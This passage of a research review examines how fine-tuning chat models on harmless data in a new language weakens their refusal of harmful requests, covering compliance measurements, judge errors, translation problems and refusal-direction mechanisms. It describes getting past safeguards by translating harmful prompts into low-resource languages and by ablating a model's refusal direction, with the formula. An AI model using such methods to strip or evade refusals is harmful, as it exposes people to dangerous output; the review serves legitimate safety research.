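Differences of that size are hard to interpret. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned models repeatedly on the same English data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Harmfulness rose every time, but in the most extreme case the final score of a 1-billion-weight Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Averaging three seeds, as Hawkins and colleagues did, reduces this noise without removing it. The order of the languages also changes in their gentler setting, where Gemma's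 English compliance was 44.1% after English tuning, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. The evidence is weak that foreign-language data harm this model's English refusal more than English data do.

It is better for Llama 3.2 1B. The next table gives the main-setting results for that model and for Qwen3 0.6B.

| Model | Tuning language | English test: before | English test: after | Own-language test: before | Own-language test: after |
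|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | same as English test | same as English test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | same as English test | same as English test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

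Tuning Llama on the English data raised its compliance with harmful English requests by 4 points, while tuning it on the same data in Portuguese or Hindi raised compliance by 15 or 16. The order was the same in the gentler setting, where compliance was 35.0% after English tuning, 42.1% after Portuguese and 43.0% after Hindi. A developer who tested the dataset in English first would have thought it nearly harmless.

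Hawkins and colleagues give an example from the same model. When asked in English for the most covert place in London to commit a murder, the parent model and all three copies tuned on English declined, but all three copies tuned on Chinese began to suggest a location.

### The fourfold rise in Portuguese

The largest increase that Hawkins and colleagues highlight is in Gemma 3 4B. After tuning on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. Its compliance also rose sharply when they tested it in other languages used for tuning.

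Testing only in English would have missed this. English tuning left Gemma 3 4B's English compliance almost unchanged, and tuning in the other languages generally lowered it. A developer who tested the Portuguese-tuned model only in English could have concluded that adaptation had made it safer.

The ratio makes the change look somewhat larger than a difference in points would. Parent models usually comply less often in other languages than in English, and a rise from a low starting point gives a high ratio. In Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese tuning raised compliance by 42 points in English and 43 points in Portuguese, but these are increases of 2.4-fold and 3.4-fold. The same problem affects the paper's broader claim, also based on ratios, that in two-thirds of cases compliance rose more in the tuning language than English tuning raised it in English. Still, whatever the English figure, a Portuguese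 speaker who uses the tuned model gets many more harmful answers than before.

The parent models may start with such low rates of harmful answers in other languages because they refuse, or because they are too weak in the language to produce a harmful answer. A study of Hausa shows that the two can be confused. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5 7B before any tuning, and an automatic judge marked every response as safe. The judge also rated 96.2% of the responses as low in quality, and manual inspection showed that the model often failed to engage with the prompt. It did little better on harmless requests, with a helpfulness score of 25.6%.

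If a parent model is safe only in this sense, tuning may raise compliance by teaching it to answer in the language, without weakening any refusal. Hawkins and colleagues mention improved language quality as a possible reason for the increases. This explanation is less convincing for Portuguese than it would be for Hausa, because Portuguese is well-resourced. They also measured perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) on Wikipedia articles in each language. Only Irish tuning changed it consistently, so the Portuguese data don't seem to have made the models much better at Portuguese. But a thousand examples might teach a model to reply in Portuguese without improving its predictions of encyclopaedia articles. A model can understand a language without replying in it, as Llama 2 did when it answered Chinese prompts in English.

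### Which languages and models are most affected?

Compliance did not rise most in the least-resourced languages. Hawkins and colleagues ranked the nine languages by how much text and labelled data exist online, and compared that ranking with the rise in compliance in the tuning language. In Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose more in the better-resourced languages, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The other four models showed no significant correlation, and no model showed one for compliance in English.

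With nine languages and twelve correlations, one or two significant results are weak evidence. If the pattern is real, it may again reflect how well the model writes each language. A very small model may write Spanish well enough to comply with a harmful request but write Irish too badly to do so. The Irish training data were also the worst translated.

Llama 3.2 3B, the larger Llama model, showed almost the opposite pattern to the larger Gemma. It complied with more harmful English requests whichever language it was tuned on. When tested in its tuning language, it complied with more harmful requests only if that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. An English test would therefore have revealed a problem in the Danish- and Greek-tuned models that a test in Danish or Greek missed, so developers need to test in both English and the tuning language.

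The models in the main experiment are smaller than most of the regional models described earlier, which have 7 to 27 billion weights. The researchers also tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights on the English and Hindi data, using the gentler setting. Compliance fell in the Qwen models, by different amounts for the two tuning languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with English requests more often after tuning, and English data raised compliance more than Hindi data did, the reverse of the result for Llama 3.2 1B. The effect can still occur in larger models, but these few runs give no reason to expect that tuning in a foreign language always makes it worse.

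### When compliance falls

Tuning made several models less likely to answer harmful requests. Qwen3 0.6B became less compliant in both tests for every tuning language except Chinese. After Hindi tuning, it complied with 4.8% of harmful Hindi requests. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B also generally complied less in English.

Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful English requests after tuning, but this is probably not an improvement in safety. Hawkins and colleagues used the same judge on replies to a small set of ordinary English requests and found that the tuned model complied with fewer of those too. They suspect that the model was breaking down. Before tuning, the model complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests, so there was little refusal to strengthen.

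Training for three passes over the data instead of one usually changed English compliance little, but often lowered compliance in the tuning language. With five passes, tested in fewer runs, compliance in the tuning language frequently dropped to zero. The team attributes this to a collapse in ability, so a developer who looked only at the compliance rate would have picked the most damaged model as the safest.

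Some falls in compliance are harder to explain. Hindi tuning in the main setting lowered Llama 3.2 1B's compliance in Hindi from 23.0% to 13.7% while raising it in English by 16 points. In the gentler setting, the Hindi rate rose slightly, to 25.3%. Stronger tuning may have damaged the model's Hindi or made it refuse more often in Hindi. We cannot tell which from the compliance rate alone, but human ratings of a sample of the Hindi replies would help.

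### Do capability scores warn of the change?

Developers usually test an adapted model on general exams, but the scores may not show whether refusal has changed. Hawkins and colleagues compared refusal with scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU exam, and found no consistent relationship.

Among the tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, those with higher exam scores tended to comply with more harmful requests, and Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while exam scores fell. In Gemma 3 4B and both Qwen models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or stayed the same. Changes in safety and capability are therefore related in some models, but a developer can't infer from the exam score whether a model has become more or less safe.

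Tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests without much change in how it handles ordinary ones. Gemma 3 1B answered about as many ordinary requests after tuning as before, even though its compliance with harmful requests had doubled. This comparison is limited because a model that already answers nearly every ordinary request cannot become much more willing to answer them. Llama 3.2 3B answered fewer ordinary requests and more harmful ones after tuning.

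The experiment also had no target for ability in the new language. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that studies of fine-tuning should aim at a specific capability, since otherwise the choice of settings is arbitrary. After Portuguese tuning, Gemma 3 1B's English compliance rose from the parent model's 30.2% to 36.8% in the gentler setting and 72.0% in the stronger, main one. If the gentler setting were enough to make a useful Portuguese assistant, 36.8% would be the relevant figure for a regional developer, and the rise would look modest. Hawkins and colleagues chose the stronger setting to make sure that the models adapted to a small dataset and to explore the risks thoroughly. That is a reasonable way to look for a danger, but a less reliable way to estimate how large it is in practice.

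They also conclude that all the tuned models drifted significantly in the gentler setting. This is too strong for Llama 3.2 1B, whose English compliance rose from 34.5% to 35.0% after English tuning.

### Measuring the change inside the models

To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues compared what happens inside each model before and after tuning. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. They recorded the hidden state h(x) at the last token of each prompt x, for 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

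v = average of h(x) over harmful prompts − average of h(x) over harmless prompts

They calculated v for the parent and for the tuned model, at a layer about 80% of the way through the network, and subtracted one from the other:

Δv = v(tuned) − v(parent)

Δv is zero if tuning leaves the model's separation of harmful from harmless prompts unchanged. To make the differences easier to compare, the team reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most, which kept 65% to 78% of the variation. They measured how much tuning changed the model by the length of Δv in those two dimensions.

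The models that moved furthest often did not show the largest change in refusal. English tuning caused the largest movement in five of the six models, yet the English-tuned version often stayed closest to the parent's compliance rate.

The direction of the change depended on the model. In both Llama models, compliance increased most when the movement was smallest. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B refused more when the movement was small, and their compliance was closer to the parent model's level when it was larger. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, showed no consistent pattern.

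Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how models handle uncertainty. They suggest that a small disturbance from foreign-language data makes the model uncertain how to treat an English prompt, so it complies or refuses too readily, depending on the model family. Most of the measured changes are too small to make a model answer or refuse nearly everything. For example, Llama 3.2 1B still failed to comply with about half of the harmful English requests after Hindi tuning.

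The measurements may also have a simpler explanation. All 88 prompts are in English, and training on English data would naturally change how a model processes them more than training on Hindi data would. The large movement after English tuning may therefore have little to do with safety, and the same measurement with Hindi prompts might show the Hindi-tuned model moving furthest. The English-tuned versions are also outliers in this analysis, so they could account for much of the link between large movements and small changes in compliance. The team did not measure uncertainty itself. Their evidence that the distance moved is a poor guide to the loss of refusal is stronger than their evidence for why.

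### Translation as a training task

Developers who adapt a model sometimes include translation pairs in the training data, as ELYZA did in the mixture it later dropped. These pairs may themselves weaken safety. *Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on summarisation, code generation, translation and classification, and found that code generation and translation weakened safety most.

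The 2024 preprint *Multitask Mayhem* gives detailed results for three models of that time. To test translation tuning, the researchers tuned each model on 1,000 harmless French-to-English examples, then sent it 205 harmful prompts that asked it to write text, write code, translate something or classify something. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92% to 97% of replies. The table shows compliance before and after the translation tuning.

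| Harmful request | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 0% → 4% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Write code | 12% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 39.2% → 25.5% |
| Translate | 91.8% → 91.8% | 14.3% → 8.2% | 29.4% → 98% |
| Classify | 51.8% → 91.1% | 23.2% → 42.9% | 80.4% → 91% |

The damage varies widely by task. Llama 3.1 8B went from translating under a third of the harmful material to translating nearly all of it, but it still declined every request to write harmful text, and it wrote less harmful code than before. A plausible explanation is that the training taught it to process passages regardless of their content. If so, it would still decline a direct request to write a message that tricks a woman out of her bank PIN, but might well translate such a message from French.

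The simple average over the four groups rises from 37% to 54% for Llama and from 39% to 48% for GPT-4o mini. For both models, only tuning on code raised it more. For Gemini, the average rises only from 11% to 13%, and tuning on classification had a larger effect. The ranking in the published abstract therefore depends on the model and on giving translation and classification requests as much weight as requests for harmful text or code.

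These results are at most indirect evidence about regional models, because French was not a new language for any of the three models tested and the training taught them to write English. The results do show that a safety test with only direct requests for harmful text, as many have, could miss nearly all of the change.

*Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) comes closer to testing a truly new language, and reports that models trained on harmless data in such a language gave unsafe answers both in that language and in English. Its main results table has no score for the untuned model, so it cannot show how many of those answers were due to the training.

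## Was the weakness there before the adaptation?

A model adapted to Thai or Hausa may refuse fewer harmful requests in that language than in English because the original model already did. Chat models get most of their safety training in English, and some refuse harmful requests far less often in other languages even before adaptation. Testing only the adapted model cannot establish whether the weakness was already there or the adaptation caused it.

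### Four refusal rates

To tell whether a weakness was already in the parent model or came from the adaptation, a tester needs refusal rates for both the parent and the adapted model, each in English and in the new language. The parent has to be the exact checkpoint the developer started from, and all four tests should use the same requests, judge and settings.

Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests.

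| | Refusals in English | Refusals in the new language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 98 | 80 | 18 |
| Adapted model | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| Change | −4 | −20 | +16 |

The adapted model refuses 34 fewer requests in the new language than in English. It inherited 18 points of that gap, and the adaptation added the other 16. If R is the refusal rate, the added part is

[R(adapted, English) − R(adapted, new)] − [R(parent, English) − R(parent, new)] = 34 − 18 = 16

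Refusal in the new language fell by 20 points, so the 16-point figure understates what its speakers lost. The figure is smaller because it subtracts the 4-point fall in English, a loss both languages share. The gap can even hide the damage completely when both languages lose about the same amount, as in the Portuguese-tuned Gemma 3 1B of Hawkins and colleagues, where compliance rose almost equally in both. Developers should therefore publish all four rates.

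A hundred requests are also too few for a firm answer. If the four results were independent, the added gap of 16 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 13.5 points, so the true gap could be from 3 to 30 points. With the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, the margin would shrink to about 6 points.

That margin covers only the choice of requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that scores also vary when the same model answers the same prompts again, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Over five repeats, the scores of tuned models generally varied more than those of their parents. More randomness also made the Llama models more harmful on average, but not the Mistral models. If a developer compares a new test of the adapted model with the parent's published score, any difference may therefore come from different settings.

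### How large is the gap in unadapted models?

Early results suggested that the inherited gap could be very large. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, reports that in 2023 Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful prompts by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages.

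Later results vary widely. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages by government safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. Human annotators judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Acceptability in the other nine languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a much larger gap for GPT-4o Mini, whose refusal rate was 46 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted harmful prompts well in all three languages studied.

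The best evidence on likely parent models comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). The researchers gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help fulfil it. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help.

One of the ten was Llama 3.1 8B, from which both AI Singapore and the Swallow team built regional models. It fetched the page for 70% of the English requests and 96% of the Swahili ones, and the resulting answers were harmful 63% of the time in English and 74% in Swahili. Multiplied together, these rates mean that it gave harmful answers to roughly 45% of all English requests and 71% of all Swahili ones. The same calculation for the newer Gemma 4 31B gives 26% and 29%. A developer adapting the Llama model to Swahili would therefore start with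 a large gap between the two languages, while one adapting the Gemma model would start with hardly any. These rates are not comparable with those from ordinary refusal tests, because the models could use a page of harmful advice.

### Incoherent replies

Incoherent replies count as non-refusals in a refusal rate, along with harmful answers, and as harmless in a harmfulness rate, along with refusals. Suppose the tester in the invented example sorts the replies into refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies, and finds that every English reply that isn't a refusal is a harmful answer.

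| | Refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, English | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Parent, new language | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Adapted, English | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Adapted, new language | 60 | 5 | 35 |

In the new language, refusals fall by 20 but harmful answers rise by 30. The extra 10 come from incoherent replies, which fall from 15 to 5 because the model has also become better able to answer. The developer wanted that improvement, but it applies to harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

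The inherited share also depends on how the gap is measured. Measured by refusals, more than half of the final gap (18 of 34 points) is inherited. Measured by harmful answers, the parent's gap is only 3 points and the adapted model's is 29, so the adaptation seems to have caused nearly all of it.

Which count is fairer depends on how the parent would have handled the 15 requests if it had been able to answer them. If it would have refused them all, its underlying refusal rate is 95%; if it would have refused none, the rate is 80%. By the same reasoning, the adapted model's underlying rate is between 60% and 65%. The adaptation therefore lowered the refusal rate by between 15 and 35 percentage points, and this test cannot narrow the range.

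Among coherent replies only, the parent refuses 80 of 85 (94%) and the adapted model 60 of 95 (63%), but these percentages cover different requests because adaptation changed which ones the model could answer. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of partly translated prompts, gives the same warning about its own check, which kept only prompts that the model had understood. The check barely changed the main estimates for Spanish and Chinese, but in a pilot it roughly halved one estimated rise in unsafe replies, from 7.2 to 3.8 points.

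### How common are incoherent replies?

Incoherent replies can be common even in a model built for many languages. In 2026, volunteers in the research community of the AI company Cohere tested its multilingual model Tiny Aya Global on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in one sentence, as many bilingual people do. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* classes a reply as "confused" if the model used the wrong language, treated the prompt as something to translate, or wrote nonsense. About 30% of the untuned model's replies were confused. A test that sorted replies only into safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts.

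The volunteers then tuned the model on harmful data, which is a different problem from adaptation with harmless text, so only the untuned figure and the classification are relevant to regional models. Mixed sentences may also be harder to parse than plain Hindi, so 30% could be too high for someone who writes in only one language.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar pattern with requests in a single language. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed near 25% of replies, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful answers does not appear to reflect better safety.

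They also asked the models to summarise each harmful request in English. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four other languages. When requests to reproduce copyrighted text are left out, harmfulness fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages on requests the models had not understood, but did not fall on those they had (67.9% and 71.0%). Much of the apparent safety therefore probably came from failing to understand the requests. When the larger models gave harmless answers, they were mostly refusing. However, an automatic judge sorted the replies, and no human checked its categories.

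Researchers can't reliably predict how often a model will fail in a language from how much text exists in that language. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts for African languages, counts off-target or incoherent replies separately. These were much more common in Igbo than in Chichewa, although both are in the benchmark's lowest resource tier. Harmless prompts also drew more such replies in the African languages than in English. A developer could therefore add harmless requests to the four tests to check the model's ability. If the parent model answers a recipe request with nonsense, a nonsense answer to a harmful request is little evidence about its safety.

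### Replies in the wrong language

A parent model may understand a request in the new language but answer in English. Llama 2's chat model did this in Li and Lee's tests, and some later models do too. The safety score of such a model in the new language partly measures how well it refuses in English.

Vij and colleagues report that annotators found one model replying in English to 62% of a set of Japanese prompts. One model answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, and neither of the two models often replied fully in Cantonese.

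Adaptation is meant to make a model answer in the new language, and that change may itself affect safety. Nawal and colleagues tested this by keeping the English request and the translated web page the same and varying the language the model was told to answer in. In four closed commercial models, harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the instruction required English to 57.4% when it required the language of the page. The increase was largest in Chinese and Hindi, at 12.3 points together, and refusals became rarer in both. The models' weights were unchanged, so some of the rise in harmful answers after an adaptation could come from the switch of language alone. In the small models, the same instruction lowered harmfulness in Igbo and Swahili by 13.3 points, probably because the models could not write a usable answer.

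A tester can reduce this problem by telling both the parent and the adapted model to answer in the new language, then recording the language of every reply. This shows whether the parent still refuses when it has to write in Thai. The tester should also run the requests without the instruction, because the parent's ordinary behaviour still matters to users.

### Judges that miss refusals

Few developers can pay native speakers to read thousands of replies, so most use a language model as judge. The safety institutes compared one such judge with human annotators. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Japanese has far more text online than Telugu, so a judge isn't necessarily reliable in a well-resourced language.

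In the Japanese team's breakdown of one model's replies to 400 prompts, humans counted 152 refusals, of which the judge recognised 67. Humans found 81 replies unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. The judge therefore understated both how often the model refused and how harmful it was.

Some of the reasons lie in how models refuse in different languages. Vij and colleagues note that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect, since a flat "no" would be impolite. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the reply. In most languages, it also often passed replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details anyway.

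The judge may make different mistakes with the two models, because adaptation can change how a model refuses, and its errors may then not cancel when the tester compares them. Suppose the parent and the adapted model each refuse 80 of 100 Japanese requests, and the judge recognises every refusal in English but only 44% of those in Japanese, as in the count above. If the parent writes half its refusals in English, it scores about 58. If the adapted model writes all of its refusals in Japanese, it scores about 35. The test then shows a loss of more than 20 points, although the refusal rate has not changed.

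*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a reliable judge should reach the same verdict on parallel texts in different languages. The institutes' judge failed this standard on a story about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition, giving different verdicts on an English version with a hero called Caleb and a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. For their next joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two judge models and had annotators record more about the quality of the replies.

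### Judges that misread nonsense

Judges can also mistake nonsense for harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned small models on ARC, a set of English multiple-choice science questions. Some of the Qwen models then also answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe. The measured harmfulness of Qwen3 8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, mostly because the model had stopped writing sentences. Other tests, such as the two-category version of the Tiny Aya test, would have counted the same replies as safe.

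They recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies alongside their safety, as a rough check on coherence. They used GPT-2 for this, an old and mainly English model, so a tester working in Thai would need a model that predicts Thai well.

The choice of test can change whether a model appears safer after tuning, even when its replies are coherent. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on school mathematics problems, was less harmful than its parent on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious prompts. A model can also refuse less without becoming more harmful, because it may answer a harmful request without giving anything dangerous. With Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose over five passes of ordinary instruction tuning while harmfulness fell. A developer with only one benchmark and one judge could honestly report either a gain or a loss in safety. These experiments were all in English, and testing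 in a new language adds translation problems.

### Translated prompts and local harms

Most safety tests in smaller languages are translations of English ones. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and the model's reply then doesn't show whether it would refuse the original. The annotator who prepared the institutes' Cantonese prompts had to correct the machine translation heavily because it kept using Mandarin. Both models also confused transliterated names and gave irrelevant answers about the wrong people. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, although native speakers might well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is very different.

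Translation errors probably explain only part of the measured gaps. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check the Igbo translations, and had other language models check whether each request kept its meaning and harmful intent. The ten models fetched the harmful page at a rate 27.5 points higher in Igbo than in English across all requests, and 23.3 points higher across only those that passed the strictest check.

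In the four-way comparison, a faulty translation distorts the inherited gap more than the added one, because the parent and the adapted model both read the same faulty prompt. It can still distort the added gap, since an adapted model with better Thai may understand and comply with a clumsy prompt that confused its parent.

Translation also carries over assumptions about what is harmful. One of the institutes' copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was legal.

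The opposite error is harder to notice, because a translated English test has no questions about dangers that exist only locally. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, replied in Hausa and recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Local details can also make an otherwise safe reply harmful. In the institutes' test, the automatic judge accepted a reply in which a model declined a Farsi request for secret defence information, but then suggested sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram.

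A parent model that has no information about a local poison can't explain how to use it, so it may seem safe. Training on local text can supply that information without weakening any refusal. Incoherent replies cause a similar problem, since a model can also seem safe because it lacks fluency. To detect missing knowledge, testers need questions written by local people.

### How often have researchers made the comparison?

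The evidence is thin. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues searched three databases for work on safety in low-resource languages, found about 1,500 records and kept 50 studies. It describes only one study of safety loss from harmless tuning in a new language, *Tongue-Tied* by Upadhayay and Behzadan, whose main results don't include the parent model for comparison. The review concludes that researchers have reported this kind of loss but "seldom evaluated" it.

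The evidence is a little better than the review suggests. The review covers only papers in English, and it cites neither Li and Lee nor Hawkins and colleagues, who both tested parent and adapted models in two languages. But Li and Lee did not count refusals. Hawkins and colleagues measured compliance in all four combinations of model and language, but their judge had only two categories, so it counted refusals and incoherent replies the same way.

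## Why would harmless text in another language weaken refusal?

Nobody has established why adaptation weakens refusal. Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different changes in English and in the adapted language. Research on what happens inside chat models when they refuse in different languages helps to judge these explanations. But most of it studies unadapted models, so applying it to regional models is an inference.

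### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is general forgetting. Further training changes weights that refusal depends on, and harmless text in the new language doesn't restore them. If the model uses the same weights to refuse in every language, it should refuse less often in English as well as in the new language.

Another possibility is that refusal depends on writing in English, because most of the refusals in the parent's training were in English. A parent that answers Thai requests in English can refuse them as it was trained to. Once adaptation makes it answer in Thai, it has to refuse in a language in which it was trained on few refusals. Refusal rates should then fall mainly in the adapted language.

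Adaptation may also help the model understand harmful requests that it previously couldn't. A parent model might answer a harmful request in Hausa with nonsense, while the adapted model understands the request and complies. Harmful answers would then replace incoherent ones, while the number of refusals stayed about the same.

The last explanation is that training on plain text may damage the chat template's markers, which Yamaguchi and colleagues expect to be crucial for making a model behave like an assistant. If so, everything the model learned in post-training should suffer, including refusal and instruction following.

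| Explanation | Refusal in English | Refusal in the adapted language | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forgetting | Falls | Falls | Other effects of post-training may weaken too |
| Refusal tied to English output | Hardly changes | Falls | The parent also refuses less when told to answer in the new language |
| Better comprehension without matching refusal | Hardly changes | Stays about level, but harmful answers replace incoherent ones | Answers to harmless requests improve |
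| Training without the chat template | Falls | Falls | All chat behaviour suffers, but only after training on plain text |

More than one of these could be true of the same model.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's hidden states (activations) largely controls whether it refuses English requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true in other languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

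The refusal direction r is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Hawkins and colleagues measured this same difference before and after tuning. Wang and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind per language. They calculated a candidate direction for every layer at the last few token positions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

To remove the direction, they scaled it to length 1 (written r̂) and subtracted the part of each activation x that lies along it:

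x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The number r̂ᵀx measures how strongly the direction is present in x. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the strength is 3 and removing the direction leaves (0, 4). To strengthen refusal, the researchers added a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αr̂. Adding it at one layer is enough, but suppressing refusal requires removing the direction at every layer.

They translated the requests from English into 13 other languages and tested several model families. Removing the English direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in all the languages. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so the models seem to use much the same internal mechanism for refusal in every language.

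A model can share one refusal switch across languages and still be less safe in some of them. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the activations for harmful and harmless requests, which often lie close together outside English and so give the model only a weak signal to refuse.

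### Directions from languages with little safety training

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that experiment. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the compliance rate in each language after removing a refusal direction calculated from one of them.

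| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and neither it nor the Tajik one raised compliance much in Bashkir or Tajik. Compliance there was already so high that little room was left, so Ivanova also calculated the share of the remaining room that each removal used up:

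Δ = (c(after) − c(before)) / (1 − c(before))

In Tajik, Δ is (0.991 − 0.920) / 0.080, or about 0.89, for the English direction and zero for the Tajik direction. In Bashkir, removing the Bashkir direction even lowered compliance.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong, because the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ = 0.63).

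The weak results may also come from how researchers estimate the direction. Wang and colleagues first dropped the harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. Qwen refused only about 8% of the Tajik requests, so if Ivanova kept this step, few examples would have been left to average. The choice of layer also matters, because the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the main test but lined up with it better in later layers.

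Adding the English direction, which is more informative about adaptation, reduced compliance from about 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism that Qwen learned mainly from other languages can therefore work, at least partly, in languages where the model rarely refuses without this intervention. The experiment covers only one model. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the machine translations without native speakers of the three tested languages.

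### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the second happens often. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

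| Model | Harmful requests refused, 10 high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

Aziz and colleagues then calculated one direction, v, from the ten high-resource languages together, and gave every request a harmfulness score:

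s(x) = h(x)ᵀv

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of request x. They chose the layer at which removing v reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removal at the middle layers nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals in the high-resource languages and left the other two models refusing less than 15% of harmful requests. ElChat's training left these middle layers alone, although changes in the first layers alter the activations that reach them.

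The scores separated harmful from harmless requests even in languages that were not used to compute v. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall than those in high-resource languages, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses. Adding v often restored refusal, but low-resource languages needed more of it.

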